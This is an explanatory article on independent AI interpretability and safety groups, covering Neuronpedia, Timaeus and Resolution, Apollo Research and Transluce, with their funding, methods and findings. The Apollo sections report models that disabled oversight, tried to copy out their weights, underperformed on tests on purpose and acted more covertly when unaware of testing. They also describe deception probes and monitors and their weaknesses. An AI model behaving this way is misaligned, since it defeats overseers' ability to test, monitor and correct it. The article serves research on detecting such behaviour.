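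Lin and Bloom then set up Decode Research with Curt Tigges, who led the study of how circuits develop over training in EleutherAI's Pythia models. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) lists Decode as the operator, Lin as the main contributor and a charity called Ashgro as fiscal sponsor, and states that there are no plans to make money from the site. Lin published the code and four terabytes of data in March 2025, according to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025).

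Labs now use the site to present their own methods. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists collaborations with Anthropic in June 2025 (on an open version of Anthropic's circuit tracing), January 2026 and May 2026, and with Google DeepMind in January 2026. In April 2026 Neuronpedia released a viewer for a small OpenAI model that writes only Python. The usual labelling software gave the model's neurons the unhelpful label "snippets of code", so the Neuronpedia team wrote a labeller that gave more specific answers, like "for loop and its iterable".

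It is harder to determine how many people use these tools in 2026. Manifund calls SAELens and Neuronpedia widely used, and Neuronpedia's partners are among the largest labs. According to Ecosyste.ms, 794 users had starred Neuronpedia's code on the code-sharing site GitHub by April 2026, but most visitors to a website never look at its code.

These collaborations let outsiders examine lab methods for free, usually on small open models. The labs also choose much of what appears on the site. Neuronpedia is useful for studying methods that labs have decided to publish, but it isn't a check on the labs.

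### Timaeus and the local learning coefficient

Timaeus began with $143,000 from four Manifund regrantors in August 2023. Its research director, Daniel Murfet, was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who later gave up a tenured post. Its executive director, Jesse Hoogland, had a master's degree in theoretical physics and had co-founded a health-technology start-up. The group wanted to use singular learning theory to explain how structure forms inside a network during training. This branch of mathematics deals with models in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour.

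Researchers often picture training as a walk downhill, where the height of the ground is the model's error, or loss. Two valleys can be equally deep, but one may be a narrow pit and the other a long trough with plenty of room to move without climbing. The local learning coefficient measures how much of this room a valley has.

To define it, take a trained network and a small tolerance ε, and consider all the nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above the trained network's. Call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

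V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and λ is the local learning coefficient. (The full formula has an extra logarithmic factor.)

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its loss is a² + b². The settings permitted by a tolerance of ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only a², then b makes no difference and the permitted settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is ½. If the tolerance is made 100 times smaller, the disc's area shrinks 100-fold but the strip's only tenfold. In simple cases like these, λ is half the number of weights that matter, so a low λ indicates a simple solution.

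Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Timaeus lists among its early outputs an explanation of a 2023 paper by Lau and colleagues, which introduced a practical estimate. The researcher repeatedly nudges the weights at random while pulling them back towards the trained values, and records the loss along the way. With n training examples, the estimate is

λ ≈ (n / log n) × (average loss nearby − loss at the trained weights)

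so a network whose loss barely rises when someone disturbs it gets a low score.

In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tracked this number while training a small two-layer language model. Its curve divided training into stages that matched changes in what the model could do. The model first learned which words commonly follow each other, then learned longer phrases, and later developed components that let it continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt.

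The coefficient showed when something had changed, but the researchers needed separate tests to find out what each stage involved. The method also requires weights from many points in training, so outsiders have to use suites like Pythia or train their own models.

### From Timaeus to Resolution

In June 2026 Timaeus and researchers from AISI's alignment team launched a nonprofit called Sequent, led by Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist. Two weeks later the founders renamed it Resolution because a friend's start-up had taken the name Sequent a month earlier, as Irving explains in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

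Resolution's *Sequent* argues that the labs' safety methods work but offer little insight into when they will fail. Resolution wants reasons for confidence that hold before anyone trains a superintelligent system, and it plans to use AI heavily in the research. One aim is to prove, under stated assumptions, that a training method becomes acceptably safe given enough time and data. The founders expect Timaeus's theory to identify the moments in training when intervening has the most effect. They don't expect it to settle what behaviour to aim for at those moments, and look to the AISI team's work on supervising powerful models for that. Interpretability is now one part of a larger alignment programme.

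Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million given outright and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. The $108 million is nearly nine times what the LTFF paid out to all 327 grantees over sixteen months. By August the organisation was approaching 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, and it aims to have 40–80 within two years.

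Manifund treats this as proof that regranting works. It calculates that if Timaeus were a company and its later funding set its share price, the original $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the regranting programme's entire budget to date. But the calculation measures success at raising money, and most of the $160 million is for work not yet done. The case does show that a small early grant can keep a group together until a large funder notices it.

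### Paying the rent and keeping the software running

Manifund's success stories are about people who stayed in the field. There is no equivalent list of grantees who ran out of money and took an ordinary job, so careers like Bloom's are weak evidence of a typical grantee's chances.

The chances of getting a grant fell after 2022. Monthly applications to the LTFF rose from about 35 in late 2021 to 90 in early 2023. According to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, the fund accepted 37% of applications in the period to April 2023 and 19% in the following eleven months. The fund was also short of money. In July 2023 its reserves were just under $1 million, about one month's spending, and it had put on hold the weakest 40% of the grants it wanted to make. About 45% of its 2022 funding had come from Open Philanthropy. The fund was trying to reduce that share, and Open Philanthropy agreed to add $2 for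 every $1 from small donors during the transition, up to $3.5 million.

Funders mainly make up for the lack of benefits with higher pay. In early 2026 Timaeus offered contractors $50–$100 an hour. It based the rate on salaries of $80,000–$160,000 and added about 30% because contractors got no health insurance or paid leave. The extra pay covers the cost of benefits but doesn't protect contractors from gaps between contracts.

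Lack of access to closed models is harder to fix with an individual grant. Resolution expects that labs may refuse to share their best models with outsiders who haven't invested heavily in security, and that some labs may not be free to decide whether to share them. It gives this as one reason to build a large organisation, which can spread the cost of security over many projects. Someone with $10,000 for computing can't do this and will mostly work on open models.

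Resolution may also reduce opportunities for junior researchers by recruiting experienced ones, as its founders acknowledge, and it doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. The founders suggest that the field create more positions like postdoctoral posts, and they have set aside a small part of their grant for outside researchers and the shared software they depend on.

That money could help with maintenance, and AI may help as well. Lin, Chanin and Hanna write that building an interpretability tool now often takes "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt", and that the harder problem is finding good tools, so they have started a public directory. But someone still has to fix a library when a new model breaks it, and neither TransformerLens nor Neuronpedia has had secure long-term funding for that work.

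More money may be coming, mostly from the same few sources. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, and *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's next wave of money depends on two stock-market listings. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* puts at about $37.8 billion if the company goes public at its February 2026 valuation. Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has given away roughly a tenth of that in its history. Resolution's founders say they stayed outside the labs partly because "we might need to yell", but some of their future donors may own shares in a lab whose approach the founders find unsafe.

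## Apollo Research: interpretability alongside model evaluation

Apollo Research is a London organisation that tests AI models for scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. Marius Hobbhahn, Lee Sharkey and several colleagues launched it in May 2023. Unlike the grantees who built TransformerLens and SAELens, they began as a full team, and they wanted to use interpretability solely to find out whether a model that behaves well in tests is deceiving its testers. Two years later, Sharkey and two colleagues had taken their interpretability work to Goodfire. In January 2026 Apollo became a company.

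### Two arms and a plan to join them

The founders thought a convincing test for deception would combine evidence from a model's behaviour and its internals. In 2023 they judged that interpretability didn't yet work well enough on the strongest models, so they planned to develop interpretability methods and behavioural tests separately and combine them later. They also expected that sufficiently capable models would fool any purely behavioural test, so auditors would eventually need some white-box access.

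Open Philanthropy recommended grants to Apollo of $1,535,480 for start-up costs in June 2023 and later $2,178,700 for general support, about $3.7 million in total. The first grant's description puts interpretability at the front of Apollo's research plans, while the second mentions capability evaluations first. *The First Year Of Apollo Research* (Apollo Research, 2024) reports that by its first anniversary Apollo had money from seven philanthropic sources and two commercial contracts, and had grown from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months.

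Apollo's interpretability team had a difficult first year. It kept its work private for six months because it feared that publishing would help others build more capable AI, and the lack of outside feedback hurt its work more than it had expected. Its most ambitious project was a new framework with a method called the Local Interaction Basis, which looked for features that matter to a network's computation and interact with few other features. The results were mostly negative. The researchers concluded that they had moved to large models before they were sure the method worked on toy models.

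Apollo's researchers had more success with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) came from MATS scholars whom Sharkey supervised, and Apollo staff developed a way to train SAEs that favours features affecting the network's output.

Apollo's behavioural work drew attention much sooner than its interpretability research. For the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Apollo built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure deceived its user. The UK AI Security Institute then hired Apollo to help build deception tests, and in 2024 OpenAI let it test the o1 model before release. Apollo found that o1 and four models from Anthropic, Google and Meta could all scheme when a test gave them a reason to. Models disabled oversight mechanisms, tried to copy out their own weights, deliberately did badly on capability tests and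 continued to deceive when questioned repeatedly.

These results removed an easy argument for safety, that a model couldn't scheme because it couldn't reason about scheming. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) concluded that this argument no longer held for frontier models in general. Developers would instead have to show that a scheming model couldn't do serious harm, or that their controls would stop it.

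### Detecting deception from activations

In mid-2024 the interpretability team began work on detecting deception from a model's activations, the closest Apollo's interpretability and evaluation arms came to combining their work. The researchers tried several white-box techniques on language-model agents and particularly wanted to know whether simple probes would still work in more realistic settings. Their preliminary conclusion in December 2024 was that a probe could serve as one safeguard among several but wasn't reliable enough on its own. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill posted the study, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, in early 2025, according to *Apollo Research (org)*, LessWrong's index of posts about the organisation.

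A linear probe for deception works like the toy layer's "contract" probe, except that it learns from examples labelled honest or deceptive. Choosing those examples is the hard part. If every deceptive example follows an instruction to lie, the probe may learn to detect the instruction instead of deception. A useful test therefore uses situations very different from the training data, such as an agent that decides to hide something without being told to.

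The probe also needs a threshold score above which it raises an alarm. Researchers usually run the probe on harmless text, set the threshold so that, say, 1% of the text triggers a false alarm, and then count how many deceptive cases score above it. They often also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

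Later work by other groups shows how much these two measures can differ. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on agents that falsified or concealed things while using tools. Its falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate and only 18.9% at 1%.

The false-alarm rate in that test applies to single turns. If an honest agent takes 50 turns and false alarms are independent, a 2% rate per turn means about 64% of honest runs would set off at least one alarm (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Real false alarms probably cluster, so the true share would be lower, but a company running thousands of agents would still want a much stricter threshold, and the probe misses the most deception at strict thresholds.

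The deceptive runs came from Google's Gemini, but outsiders can't read Gemini's activations, so the researchers replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used its activations. A probe of this kind can usefully detect a transcript that another model represents as deceptive, but it can't detect a lie that Gemini has hidden well enough to leave no trace in the text. Detecting such lies was the original reason for wanting interpretability.

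Probes for deception also work better on larger models. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in open models. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy above 7 billion and passed 90% on versions trained to reason step by step. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use probes on frontier models, but discouraging for researchers who can afford only small ones. The team also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions in the activations that carried information about deception, depending on the model, so there is unlikely to be a single "lying" feature to monitor.

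### What happened when o3 stopped thinking about tests

In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI studied ways of training frontier models not to scheme. One experiment from that project, which did not use activations, has influenced Apollo's later arguments more than the probe study has.

The problem was evaluation awareness. Models sometimes write in their chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning they produce before answering) that a situation looks like a test. The researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to remove or add remarks about being tested, then measured how often the model went on to take a covert action.

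| Change to o3's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Remarks about being tested removed | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Remarks about being tested inserted | 24.5% | 18.6% |

Removing remarks about being tested from o3's reasoning nearly doubled its rate of covert actions, and inserting them cut the rate by about a quarter. The two starting rates presumably differ because the first set of reasoning already contained such remarks and the second did not. If so, the figures are consistent, since o3 took covert actions about 24% of the time in both cases when the remarks were absent.

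This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the reasoning and observed the result. It also means that a score from an ordinary behavioural test may overstate how well the model behaves. However, the experiment covers only one model, and this method can edit only written reasoning. A model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

The work needed OpenAI's cooperation because ordinary users can't edit o3's reasoning. It was still a behavioural test, though with unusually good access, and Apollo's interpretability team had little to do with it. Much of that team had left by the time the results came out.

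### The interpretability team moves to Goodfire

In December 2024 Apollo still intended to expand its interpretability work. In its 18-month update, it argued that most research in the field followed directions the frontier labs were also pursuing, and that an organisation outside the labs should independently improve and attack the methods. Apollo wanted to be that organisation and was looking for a large funder. Sharkey signed the update as chief strategy officer.

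On 25 January 2025, Lee Sharkey's team published its first paper on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts, under Apollo's name. By June, Sharkey's LessWrong profile listed Goodfire as his employer. The decision therefore came at most about six months after the update.

Sharkey explained it later that year in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*. He and his colleagues had concluded that Apollo should "double down on the evals side of things", which left his team "a bit in the lurch". Everyone agreed it was the right step, he said, and he stayed somewhat involved with Apollo. Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq, who had run the interpretability work with him from the start, moved as well. Sharkey's account is friendly and he has ties to both organisations, so he may have left out disagreements, but Apollo's later hiring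 and research plans are consistent with what he said.

Money probably mattered too, because the team's experiments need a lot of computing power. Sharkey agreed completely when the interviewer suggested that Goodfire's $50 million funding round, and its ability to raise private capital in general, had helped its case. At the end of 2024, Apollo had about nine months of spending in reserve. Its leaders wanted to pay "less uncompetitive" salaries and had complained in two successive updates about the time they spent raising funds.

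The two organisations were already close. Tom McGrath, one of Apollo's three official advisers in 2024, co-founded Goodfire with Eric Ho after Sharkey introduced them. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, Sharkey had earlier worked on SAEs at Conjecture, the company that two of EleutherAI's founders started. Apollo had asked a philanthropist to fund a research group outside the labs, and such a group now exists in some form, but at a company with investors.

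### The argument for white-box access

Apollo has continued to argue that outside testers need to see inside models. Sharkey, Hobbhahn and their colleague Jérémy Scheurer helped write *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* in 2024, when Apollo described interpretability-based evaluation as a core part of its vision. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the AI auditing nonprofit AVERI, bases this argument on evaluation awareness.

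The argument starts from the o3 result. Models behave differently when they think someone is testing them, and recent system cards (the reports developers publish with new models) record several frontier models speculating that they are being tested. An evaluator who can read the chain of thought will catch this when the model writes it down. But Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview found evaluation awareness in the written reasoning 0.8% of the time, and found unwritten awareness in the activations 6.5% of the time. So an evaluator without access to activations could miss most evaluation awareness.

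Apollo and AVERI ask for access to raw reasoning, activations, fine-tuning and versions of the model with fewer safety restrictions. They also ask for what they call steerable endpoints. When Anthropic suppressed the concept of being tested in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. Apollo wants labs that can control a model this way to let outside evaluators do so too. More generally, it wants outside evaluators to get whatever access the lab's own evaluators had, unless the lab can show that the access is unnecessary or that something else works as well.

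The figures for Mythos Preview differ, which supports the request in a way the essay doesn't mention. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's report that the model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural suite. Astral Codex Ten's figures were between 8% and 17%. The estimates come from different methods and sets of tests, and an outsider without access to the model can't tell which estimate matters most.

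Labs have reasons to refuse access to activations and fine-tuning. It could help a competitor copy a model, and every extra person with access is a security risk. Apollo and AVERI reply that evaluators could work in isolated environments, but they leave the technical details to others. They also claim that a model's activations are harder to disguise through training than its outputs. This is plausible but far from settled, and the probe results above show that a real signal in the activations can be too weak to rely on. Suppressing a concept inside a model may also disturb other things, so some of the extra misbehaviour could be a side effect of the intervention.

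It's less clear who at Apollo would use the access. In autumn 2025, Apollo advertised for people to work on safety evaluations, the science of scheming, and control and monitoring (*Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*). *Apollo Update May 2026* describes teams for scheming research, monitoring and governance, but none for interpretability. The scheming researchers now mainly study whether longer and more demanding training makes models more likely to scheme, and evaluations have become their second priority. The white-box essay credits Apollo's Science team for the underlying research, but every activation-based result in it comes from Anthropic. Apollo's contribution is the o3 experiment, which edited text.

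An evaluator may not need a team that invents new methods, since training a probe is routine and Apollo's researchers could use a lab's existing tools. But an evaluator who relies on the lab's own method for reducing evaluation awareness has to know whether it works. If it suppresses only the most obvious signs, evaluation awareness will still make the model look safe. Detecting this takes the kind of expertise that moved to Goodfire.

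By late September 2026, Apollo was calling for outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, not just access to a model shortly before release. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Apollo argued in a blog post that tests on a finished model couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It has since reported on a four-month pilot of the idea at OpenAI.

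### From nonprofit to company

Apollo began under the fiscal sponsorship of Rethink Priorities, a research charity. Its founders considered both a nonprofit and a public benefit corporation (PBC) from the start. They were wary of the PBC and said they would ideally rely on philanthropic or public money so that their finances wouldn't conflict with safety. At the end of 2024 Apollo had its own US nonprofit and planned to leave Rethink Priorities within months. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving to become a PBC.

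*Apollo Research is becoming a PBC* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives demand as the main reason for the change. Labs and other customers wanted more of Apollo's research and testing, and its managers thought it would be hard to meet that demand as a nonprofit. They also expect AI safety to become a large market, and want to help shape it. The venture firm 50Y led the seed round (a start-up's first substantial investment), with money from Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson and others. Philanthropy still pays for part of the research and governance work. Apollo's product, Watcher, monitors coding agents, blocks or redirects dangerous actions and, by Apollo's account, processes trillions of tokens a month.

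Two features of the new structure are meant to protect the mission. The third board seat, and the sixth if the board grows that far, go to "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, holds the first of these seats. He had been an official adviser to Apollo since 2024, so he knows the organisation well but is less of an outsider than the title suggests. The other two directors on the three-seat board can outvote him. Mission directors would still be a minority with two of six seats, and the announcement doesn't mention a veto.

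The other safeguard concerns research that donors had already paid for. A charity can't just give its assets to a company with shareholders, so an outside firm valued the intellectual property Apollo wanted to transfer, and the new company bought it from the nonprofit at that price. The nonprofit is to spend what it has left in line with its mission, for example on studying scheming. The announcement discloses neither the price nor the size of the seed round, so outsiders can't judge whether the charity got a good deal.

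Hobbhahn made the general case in a personal post, *The case for AGI safety products* (Hobbhahn, 2026). He thinks selling safety tools makes sense only where paying customers want roughly the same things that reduce extreme risks. He believes monitoring meets this condition because future dangerous systems will probably be scaled-up versions of today's agents. A company that monitors agents also sees real failures that a research group would struggle to obtain. He estimates that automated safety research could use $10–100 million of computing in 2026 or 2027, and argues that investors usually move faster than foundations.

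The argument from scale looked weaker by the summer of 2026 than it had in January. Resolution, the nonprofit that Timaeus joined, got its $160 million grant after six weeks of talks. A foundation can evidently move quickly for a few favoured groups. Apollo, by contrast, had received two early Open Philanthropy grants by 2024 that together came to less than the bottom of Hobbhahn's range.

Hobbhahn acknowledges that a company might start by selling safety evaluations to labs, find that the labs pay more for capability evaluations and training environments, and drift towards those. He also worries about his own motivated reasoning, since almost any compromise for profit can be defended as helping safety in the long run. He says the case for monitoring "has not yet been verified in practice".

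A commenter on *The case for AGI safety products* argued that a monitor that catches an agent's mistakes makes the agent more useful, so companies deploy more agents and building the underlying models becomes more profitable. Apollo's side replied that monitors are very unlikely to advance the strongest models, and that faster coding outside the labs does little harm. This answers the worry about capabilities better than the worry about profits, which the commenter then raised again. Another commenter, from the safety start-up Fulcrum Research, questioned the choice of a PBC because they had seen no sign that early investors cared about it. If investors don't mind PBC status, it has little downside for Apollo, but it probably doesn't restrain them much either.

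So far the drift Hobbhahn fears is hard to see in Apollo's research, which has moved towards basic questions about scheming that no customer is likely to pay for. The monitoring business creates a more immediate conflict. In 2026, while selling its own monitor for coding agents, Apollo looked for weaknesses in the systems that approve or block the actions of Anthropic's Claude coding agents and OpenAI's Codex. It published accounts of both pilots and is working with OpenAI to fix the vulnerabilities it found. Apollo published rules on conflicts of interest in November 2025, but labs still have to consider that the company testing their monitors also sells one, and a favourable report now concerns one of Apollo's clients. Apollo's website carries an endorsement from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

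## Transluce: a nonprofit building public tools for inspecting models

Transluce is a nonprofit lab that builds software for examining AI models, mostly by using other AI models. Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched it in October 2024. Steinhardt, an assistant professor at UC Berkeley, had worked at OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. Schwettmann is a research scientist at MIT with a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences. Like Apollo, Transluce started by studying both the internals and the behaviour of models, and its best-known product now deals with behaviour. It still has an interpretability programme and is still a nonprofit, unlike Apollo.

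In the letter announcing Transluce, the founders argued that AI companies can't be the main judges of their own models' safety because they have a commercial interest in the result. They said outsiders need good tools to assess models themselves, and that nobody can check a tool a lab keeps private. Transluce therefore planned to publish its tools and try them first on open-weight models, where anyone could repeat the analysis. It would work with labs and governments after the tools had survived public criticism, but it didn't follow that order for long. Within about a year, Transluce had tested an unreleased OpenAI model, and its software had been used in the pre-release safety analysis of Anthropic's Claude 4.

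One reader of the letter objected that publishing a test lets developers train for it until a good score means nothing. The reader added that if Transluce ran its tests as a service, it would at least know how many attempts a lab had made. Training for the test is a serious problem for a fixed test or a published lie detector. It matters less for a general search tool, because a developer can't prepare for every question an outsider might ask with it.

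### Donors and customers

Around the end of 2025, Transluce set out to raise $11 million for the year, including $2 million through Manifund. About 20% of its funding was earned revenue. It hoped to build that revenue into a sustainable business and use donations for public-interest work that customers wouldn't buy. It planned to spend 60% of new money on expanding its existing research, including a tenfold increase in computing, and 15% on evaluating new models and urgent risks such as harm to children. Most of the rest would go to governance and new projects.

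Transluce seems to have raised little through Manifund, where the record of Steinhardt's account lists four donations of $10,000 and one of $250, about 2% of what he asked for. Most of Transluce's money must come from elsewhere, but the appeal names no donors, so a reader can't tell how much comes from people with a stake in the labs.

Transluce is also a contractor to the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the EU's AI law. Transluce lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Thinking Machines among the users of its software but doesn't say which of them pay. It has published a policy on independence and helped write a shared standard for outside evaluators.

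### A description for every neuron

Transluce's first interpretability tool described individual neurons instead of using sparse autoencoders. Neurons need no extra training, and Transluce found that they were still useful for understanding a model. OpenAI had tried this in 2023, when it used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in the much older GPT-2. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people.

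Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They first ran the model over a million chat conversations and a large sample of web text, and kept the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. Because the neurons can also have negative activations, the researchers separately collected the passages where each neuron's activation was most negative. One neuron is strongly positive on phrases like "east coast" and strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest.

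A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, then reads 10 to 20 of these passages with the active words marked and proposes a description. A single description is often inaccurate, so the model proposes 25 from varying selections of passages. For one neuron, the proposals included technical terms (a score of 0.01), the capital letters A and B (0.28), and word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB" (0.86). The software keeps the highest-scoring description.

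The score comes from simulation, the OpenAI test that EleutherAI found expensive, with a model called the simulator predicting activity from 0 to 10. The researchers compare these predictions with the real activations on 20 passages where the neuron is very active and five random ones. They use the Pearson correlation,

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

where aᵢ is the real activation on token i, pᵢ is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages. Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 10 and 0. Predictions of 0, 0, 5 and 0 earn a perfect 1, because only the pattern counts. Predictions of 0, 5, 5 and 0, which wrongly include a second word, earn 0.58.

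Large models were too slow to use as the simulator, so Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama instead. They also trained GPT-4o mini on the best descriptions of 2,000 neurons so that it needed fewer attempts to write a good one. The whole database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents a neuron. EleutherAI's feature-labelling method is far cheaper, but Transluce's figure covers 25 attempts at describing both the positive and negative side of each neuron, plus scoring.

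Four experts wrote descriptions of a few neurons for comparison with the software's. The most successful expert, a member of the research team, then spent six hours describing 100 neurons, using the simulator's scores to improve the drafts.

| Simulator | Software's average score | Human expert's average score | Neurons on which the software won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B trained for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
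| Llama 70B with instructions only | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The trained simulator had learned from descriptions much like the software's, which may have favoured the software. The software still leads with the untrained simulator, but by less. The expert also made about three attempts per neuron, while the software made 25. The software seems to match a careful person on this measure at a tiny fraction of the cost. Neither comes close to fully explaining a neuron's activity, since a correlation of 0.61 leaves more than 60% of the variation unexplained. Choi and colleagues also didn't run the pipeline on a randomised network, a check the Bristol group later recommended.

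The descriptions cover only a neuron's strongest activity, and Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activity. A single description also works poorly for a neuron with several meanings. The researchers saw "bible" neurons active on text unrelated to the Bible. *NeuronScope* (2026) presents a method that uses several AI agents to split a neuron's behaviour into separate meanings and describe each one.

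### Changing an answer

Choi and colleagues made the descriptions searchable through an interface called Monitor. When a user asks Llama a question, Monitor shows which neurons were involved in the answer, grouped by topic. The user can then strengthen or suppress a whole group and ask again.

One user, commenting under the Transluce letter, described using Monitor to correct Llama's answer that there were no Rs in "berry". Monitor showed active groups of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two.

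This is causal evidence, but it covers only one question. Someone who suppresses one group of neurons after another until the right answer appears will sometimes succeed by luck. To claim that rupee neurons cause counting errors, a researcher would need to suppress them while testing many other words and check that Llama can still talk about Indian prices.

### Training a model to explain a model

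Describing each neuron this way takes a lot of reading. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues from Transluce and MIT tried training a model to give the explanation directly.

They trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model, using existing interpretability methods to supply the correct answers:

- What makes this feature active? The answers were Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features.
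- What would the model answer if researchers swapped in activations from another prompt? For example, they ran "Paris is the capital of", replaced activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded the result.
- Would the answer change without this part of the prompt, such as a hint? They deleted it and looked.

For the feature questions, the researchers insert the feature into the explainer's input as if it were a word. When trained on tens of thousands of examples, an explainer learns to describe features that were not in its training data.

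Li and colleagues tested whether a model can explain itself better than another model can, an advantage they call privileged access. They trained several models to explain the same target, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Explainer | Match with Neuronpedia's labels | Score on ordinary activations | Score on differences between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
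| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after extra alignment | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Copying the label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

All scores are out of 100. A language model judged the match with the labels and agreed with people 81% of the time. The other two columns use Transluce's simulator on material unlike the training data.

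The 70-billion-parameter model is far more capable than the target, but it explained the target less well, especially on unfamiliar material. With only 0.8% of the training examples, the target did about as well as the label-copying method did with all of them.

"Privileged access" overstates this result, though. Llama 3 8B, a different model from the same family, did as well as the target itself. The 70B model's match score rose from 63.9 to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a component to translate the target's activations into the 70B model's own. Li and colleagues found that explainers did better the more they resembled the target, so the advantage probably comes from similar internals rather than self-knowledge. The explainers also learn from SAE labels, which have the problems that EleutherAI found.

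If the result holds for larger models, outsiders would be at a disadvantage, because the best explainer of a closed model would be that model or a close relative, and only its developer could train such an explainer.

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a system that answers questions about Llama 3.1 8B and lets the reader check what each answer is based on. An encoder reads the model's activations and picks 16 concepts for each token from a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder, a lightly retrained copy of Llama, receives only those concepts and the question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to pick concepts that are useful in general.

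The first stage of training needs no labels. The researchers split web text into three stretches of 16 tokens, give the encoder Llama's activations on the middle one, and train the decoder to predict the last one. They then train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama has assumed about its user, such as whether the user is married.

In one example, Llama refused a harmful request and cited the user's safety, while the decoder gave legal liability as the reason. Concepts labelled as relating to liability were active, but Huang and colleagues rightly treat this explanation as speculative, since an active concept may not have influenced the refusal. The labels can also be strange. When Llama had reason to think a user was male, the relevant concepts were for the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The concepts became little more interpretable after about 100 million tokens of training, and ordinary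 SAEs allowed 50 active features overtook them.

### Docent

Docent, Transluce's most widely used product, uses language models to search for problems in transcripts of AI agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools. A transcript can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and one evaluation may produce hundreds of them, so few people will read them all.

Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)* describes how Transluce used Docent to find a flaw in InterCode, a benchmark that tests agents on computer tasks. Agents were trying to use software packages missing from the test environment. Adding the packages was enough to improve the results, so the agents had looked less capable than they were. A similar flaw in a test for dangerous hacking skills could make a risky model look safe.

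In a later case, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench. The mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, which hosts a recruiting page for Transluce, reports that Docent traced the drop to time-outs. The new model ran out of time on 49% of tasks, compared with 29% for the old one, and the instructions never mentioned a time limit. Transluce concluded that the model's ability hadn't declined, but whether the lower score matters depends on its use, since a customer with a deadline would care about speed.

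Docent also helps users define the behaviour they are looking for. For example, Schwettmann points out in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that people disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Docent turns a loose description into a detailed rubric that a language model applies to each transcript.

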